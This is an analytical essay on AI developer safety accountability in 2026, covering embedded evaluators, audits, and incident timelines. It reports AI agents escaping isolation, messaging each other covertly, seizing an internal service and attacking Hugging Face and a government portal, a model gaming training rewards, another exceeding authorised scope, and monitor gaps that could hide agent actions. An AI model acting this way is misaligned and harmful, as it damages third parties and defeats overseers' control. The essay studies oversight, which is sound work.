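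A rating is more reliable when the evidence is a public document. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers concluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies. Changes in rank are harder to interpret. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but a company can rise because it published more or because a competitor got worse, even if its own engineers work exactly as before. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is deliberately narrower, rating only what developers disclose.

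### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such access is needed because a test of the finished model misses what happens while the company trains it and uses it internally. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, and only someone inside the company can check, for example, whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

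The companies and evaluators then had to agree on who controlled the findings. On 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By then more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

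Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company laptops, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

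OpenAI announced four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' terms differ from one another and from METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of the company's risk teams |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
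| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run so far; monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

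OpenAI hasn't yet delivered what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance.

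Slack messages are important evidence of practice, because a worry that never became a ticket may appear only there. An assessor who can't read them will mostly see the findings that somebody chose to record formally.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may see and whom they may meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The objection is fair, but some of the terms make the problem less serious. Transluce takes no payment and will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It will also publish which of its requests OpenAI declined, which gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often, since it may have to explain its refusals in public.

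Evaluators who take no money from a company still depend on it for access. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six over three visits. They received fuller transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said that worry about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Few auditors are so candid about this kind of influence, and it is a reason to read such reports with some caution.

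Readers may also have to take the main evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out of an arrangement that predated the embedded programme, opens with a note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check but said the details could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but information about safety duties is less sensitive. A company can disclose how many launches its safety findings delayed without revealing how it trains a model.

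METR's work at Anthropic covers safety practices, so it comes closest to testing what this kind of reorganisation is supposed to change. The four projects at OpenAI mostly examine models, tests and monitoring. They could show that a safeguard doesn't work, but they wouldn't necessarily show that a product manager was ignoring every warning from his engineers.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a design that would fit this gap, in which a developer makes a claim about safety and an evaluator tries to verify or refute it. Apollo has in mind claims about models that secretly work against their developers, but a company could add one about itself, such as "No model went into internal use this year with an unanswered objection from the safety staff." An evaluator with access to messages and release records could test that claim in a few weeks.

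### Audits by law and government testers

Companies can end these voluntary arrangements. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a developer to drop an auditor it dislikes. Auditors who check whether a company followed its own safety framework should find policies that nobody carries out, but they could still pass a company that follows an ineffective policy. Developers that expect an audit in 2028 would benefit from keeping good records now, because an auditor can't work out from an organisation chart what teams did in 2026.

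The US government's body for testing AI models is weaker than its name suggests. The centre, part of the Commerce Department, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings, while others think the centre may gain influence and money.

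Methods for testing AI agents are also underdeveloped. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies these methods, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Checking only that the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

With more money and better tests, governments would learn more about models, but still little about whether an engineer's objection had delayed one, because that information is in the company's records. The European Union's AI Office is better placed to find this out, since it can ask for the records of key decisions that the code of practice requires.

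## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about responsibility

Outsiders can't normally see who raised an objection inside an AI company, who heard it and who decided. After several serious incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published parts of that record. Their accounts have gaps, and both companies had reasons to present themselves well. Readers can still learn more from these accounts than from an organisation chart about who was responsible for a safeguard, who noticed when it failed, and how long it took somebody to stop the work.

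### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It removed some of its usual safeguards, which would have hidden the models' full abilities, and relied on keeping the models off the internet. Agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

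People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem long before. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed, and what | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't understand this in early July |
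| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were messaging each other | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took it offline and made repairs; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
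| 19–20 July | Responders traced a new alert and connected it to the attack | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to stop the tests, and most of that delay came after somebody had noticed. By 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were messaging each other. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, so they repaired the service and let the tests resume. In the email example, Martin's duty to answer Sam's test result is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

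*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the report, describes a decision not to pass the information up the chain. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because OpenAI's account shows that the information didn't reach the right people but doesn't show whether anyone chose to withhold it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

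It is also unclear who could have stopped the test in June. The on-call staff gave advice, so the decision may have belonged to someone else. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, so the old rules were probably not clear enough. Responders had trouble finding everything they needed to stop. By 23 July they had reports that all work with the research models involved had ended, but six days later they shut down another version that was still available.

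OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on most internal coding work and many large training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch this behaviour with hindsight from the incident. An alert also helps only if the person who receives it acts, and the on-call staff had received one on 27 June.

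The company changed that part of the process too. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff would now need a reason to let a test continue, when in June they let one run because they saw no need to stop it. This seems to me the most useful change OpenAI made. The company also provided resources for it, and estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

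Three teams share this duty, though, and each might wait for the others. OpenAI is working on software to end a test when nobody answers an alert, which would solve that problem but wouldn't prevent someone from wrongly dismissing an alert. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

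METR's investigation can't settle who inside OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the late-May sighting, and the review didn't cover OpenAI's response. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relies on the same technical report to describe the missed warnings.

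### Anthropic's tests in an outside company's environment

Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions, during hacking tests in an outside company's environment where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Representative Greg Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own failure. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The office is a critic, but the dates support its argument.

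Responsibility for the safeguard was split between the outside company, which ran the environment, and Anthropic, which supplied models without their usual protection against hacking. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It watched some high-risk tests as they happened but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits of the models before release had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour.

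Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices. Testers should confirm before each test that the environment is closed, watch the model as it works, and end any run that goes outside its agreed scope. These duties can be checked, but Anthropic's post doesn't name anyone at Anthropic who has to check them, so part of the earlier gap in responsibility remains.

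The same post describes how Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move began in April, well before Anthropic discovered the incidents, so it was not a response to them. The security team led a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

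But the first of the three incidents happened in the same month that effort began. Anthropic says its security and monitoring work did not cover evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Another Anthropic safeguard had a similar gap. The company runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters were off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As with OpenAI's monitoring, Anthropic had built the safeguard but hadn't applied it everywhere people used the models.

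Anthropic's experience also suggests a limit to OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Automated checks had flagged faulty training environments (the tasks and scoring systems in which a model learns), but some reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A company could also have a second person review a sample of dismissed warnings each month.

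### Telling the Australian government

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it connected them to the attack. It took longer to tell the Australian government that its agents had got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that emerged after the attack on Hugging Face.

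OpenAI may have had good reasons for the delay. It was searching through old records of its agents' activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. It would have needed time to confirm what had happened in each case. But the technical report of 26 August listed coordinating notices to affected parties among the decisions for which OpenAI still had to clarify responsibility. So perhaps nobody clearly had the job of deciding when to tell Australia.

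In the email example, Petra has 24 hours after hearing of a leak to decide whether the company must notify a regulator. A similar deadline at OpenAI would have led to a recorded decision, even if that decision was to wait a week for better evidence.

### Decisions that slowed development

Both companies also stopped or delayed work because of safety findings.

| Company and month in 2026 | Finding | What the company gave up |
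|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model in training was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly | Three days of training, which it rolled back |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments were outpacing the staff who checked them | Changes to those environments for about a month; it flagged more than 10% of them and reinstated them only once fixed |
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run was on hold for longer |
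| Anthropic, August | Its models' unauthorised access to real systems | Higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Training of its most capable models for 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | The model's planned October release |

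The last entry comes from a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, and the others come from the companies' own accounts. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

These decisions are better evidence than a new department or a training course, because in each case a company changed its plans in response to a finding and gave something up to do so. OpenAI says its August measures required substantial engineering work and caused expensive delays to research. However, the pause was only partial, and smaller training runs and work on customers' products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

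The motives are harder to judge. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI faced bad press and possible legal action, so it might have paused in August even if its executives had cared little about safety. OpenAI presents the pause as acting on its commitment to slow or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. The cancelled GPT-6.1 release and Anthropic's February rollback are stronger evidence that a test result can change a decision, because both companies acted on warning signs in their own models. Inc. Russia mentions reports of a delay to a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed any connection with the incidents, so the delay shouldn't count as a safety decision unless better evidence appears.

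OpenAI used the September pause to test its repairs. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

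On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two reviewers it had since fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes.

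None of this shows which structure works better. The public accounts don't identify who proposed each pause, who argued against it, or whether the head of safety could have imposed it alone. A chief executive can order a pause whether safety staff sit in a central team, in product teams or under research. OpenAI paused training while its safety teams reported to a research executive, and Anthropic did so with its standing safety teams. Crediting a structure would require a case where it gave someone the authority to stop work that research or product managers wanted to continue. Anthropic's April effort comes closest, since its security team could override research, but the company hasn't said whether anyone resisted.

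### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn, thinks the main problem is culture. In an October essay in the Atlantic, he criticised "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable, and that companies can't accept such failures as their models become more capable.

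Robinson helped write OpenAI's rules and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. Yet in an essay quoted at length by Zvi Mowshowitz, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, in three and a half years he never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft safety or preventing nuclear meltdowns. He wanted AI companies to rely more on such expertise, and to develop new science for making models behave safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable ones.

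OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The table supports the second claim. But Robinson could say that pausing after an accident is still trial and error, even if the company takes the error seriously. The quoted statement also doesn't address his point about expertise, which OpenAI could answer by naming employees who have it.

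Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". He agreed that the AI field had not adopted enough safety engineering from other fields, but he thought the practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Robinson also wrote that the need was new, because the latest systems were far more dangerous than those of six months earlier, so the two disagree less than their tone might suggest.

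Others disagreed about iterative deployment itself. Miles Brundage, formerly head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, regretted helping spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws when doing so speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the approach a massive success and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people found that out through iterative deployment.

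Robinson's argument only partly fits the attack on Hugging Face, because the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so OpenAI wasn't deploying it in the usual sense. But the events of early July look very much like trial and error. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the faults they knew about, and two days later the hacking tests were running again. An airline that found a comparable fault might have kept the aircraft on the ground until it understood the cause. OpenAI's approach was closer to this in September, when it tried to break its own repairs before it resumed training.

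Robinson's remedy has limits too. NASA and Boeing employed many people with aviation safety experience, but the Columbia accident and the 737 MAX crashes still happened. Experts from those industries would also need the authority to stop work. Their methods could help OpenAI pass on warnings, install independent layers of protection and practise shutting systems down. Shutdowns need attention, since Robinson cited an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But nobody in aviation knows how to give a model the right goals, which Robinson says is unsolved science.

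He also wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the company's pace made this nearly impossible. If someone so closely involved in its launches felt this way, OpenAI's main problem may have been too little time to consider warnings, more than a shortage of warnings. This is one former employee's judgement, though it is consistent with what happened in June and July.

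### Did reorganising safety teams cause the incidents?

The dates rule out the simplest argument linking OpenAI's closed safety teams to its runaway agents. The internal team's sighting in late May and the on-call advice of 27 June both came before OpenAI put its safety teams under research and divided up Preparedness in July. OpenAI had a single head of Preparedness throughout May, June and the attack, yet the warning did not reach the right people. It isn't public whether monitoring internal tests was part of his job.

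OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team in 2024 might have contributed, because some members might have insisted on monitoring these tests. Supporting this claim would require evidence that the team's work ended when the team closed and that it would have covered such tests.

The September incident followed the July changes, but the timing alone is weak evidence against them. By then OpenAI had more capable models and was searching much harder for problems, and either could increase the number of recorded incidents under any team structure. There is also no comparison case in which OpenAI kept its old teams and ran the same tests, so nobody can say how many incidents it would have had without the changes.

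Anthropic is an imperfect substitute for that comparison. It is better known for stable safety teams, yet its models also gained unauthorised access to real systems, and the company took about three months to notice. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to launch, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The cases differ because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but its report shows that such incidents can happen without pressure to ship a product.

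Structure may still matter. Nothing Anthropic disclosed in July was on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face, and a better structure might reduce the damage without preventing every incident. The two companies may also share a weakness that isn't visible in their organisation charts. Both had built strong protections for customers but applied them less consistently to tests, where they deliberately switched some off. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be making Joan responsible for the product's filter while Sam attacks an unfiltered copy connected to the real mail system. The company should name someone to protect each place where the model runs, including test copies, contractors' accounts and outside laboratories.

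California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually produce better evidence about the company. The state's attorney general calls the attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, and alleges at least 80 incidents. OpenAI says it is being singled out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. If the case makes public the messages that OpenAI's staff sent in late May and June, outsiders could learn who received the first warning and whether anyone asked to stop the tests.
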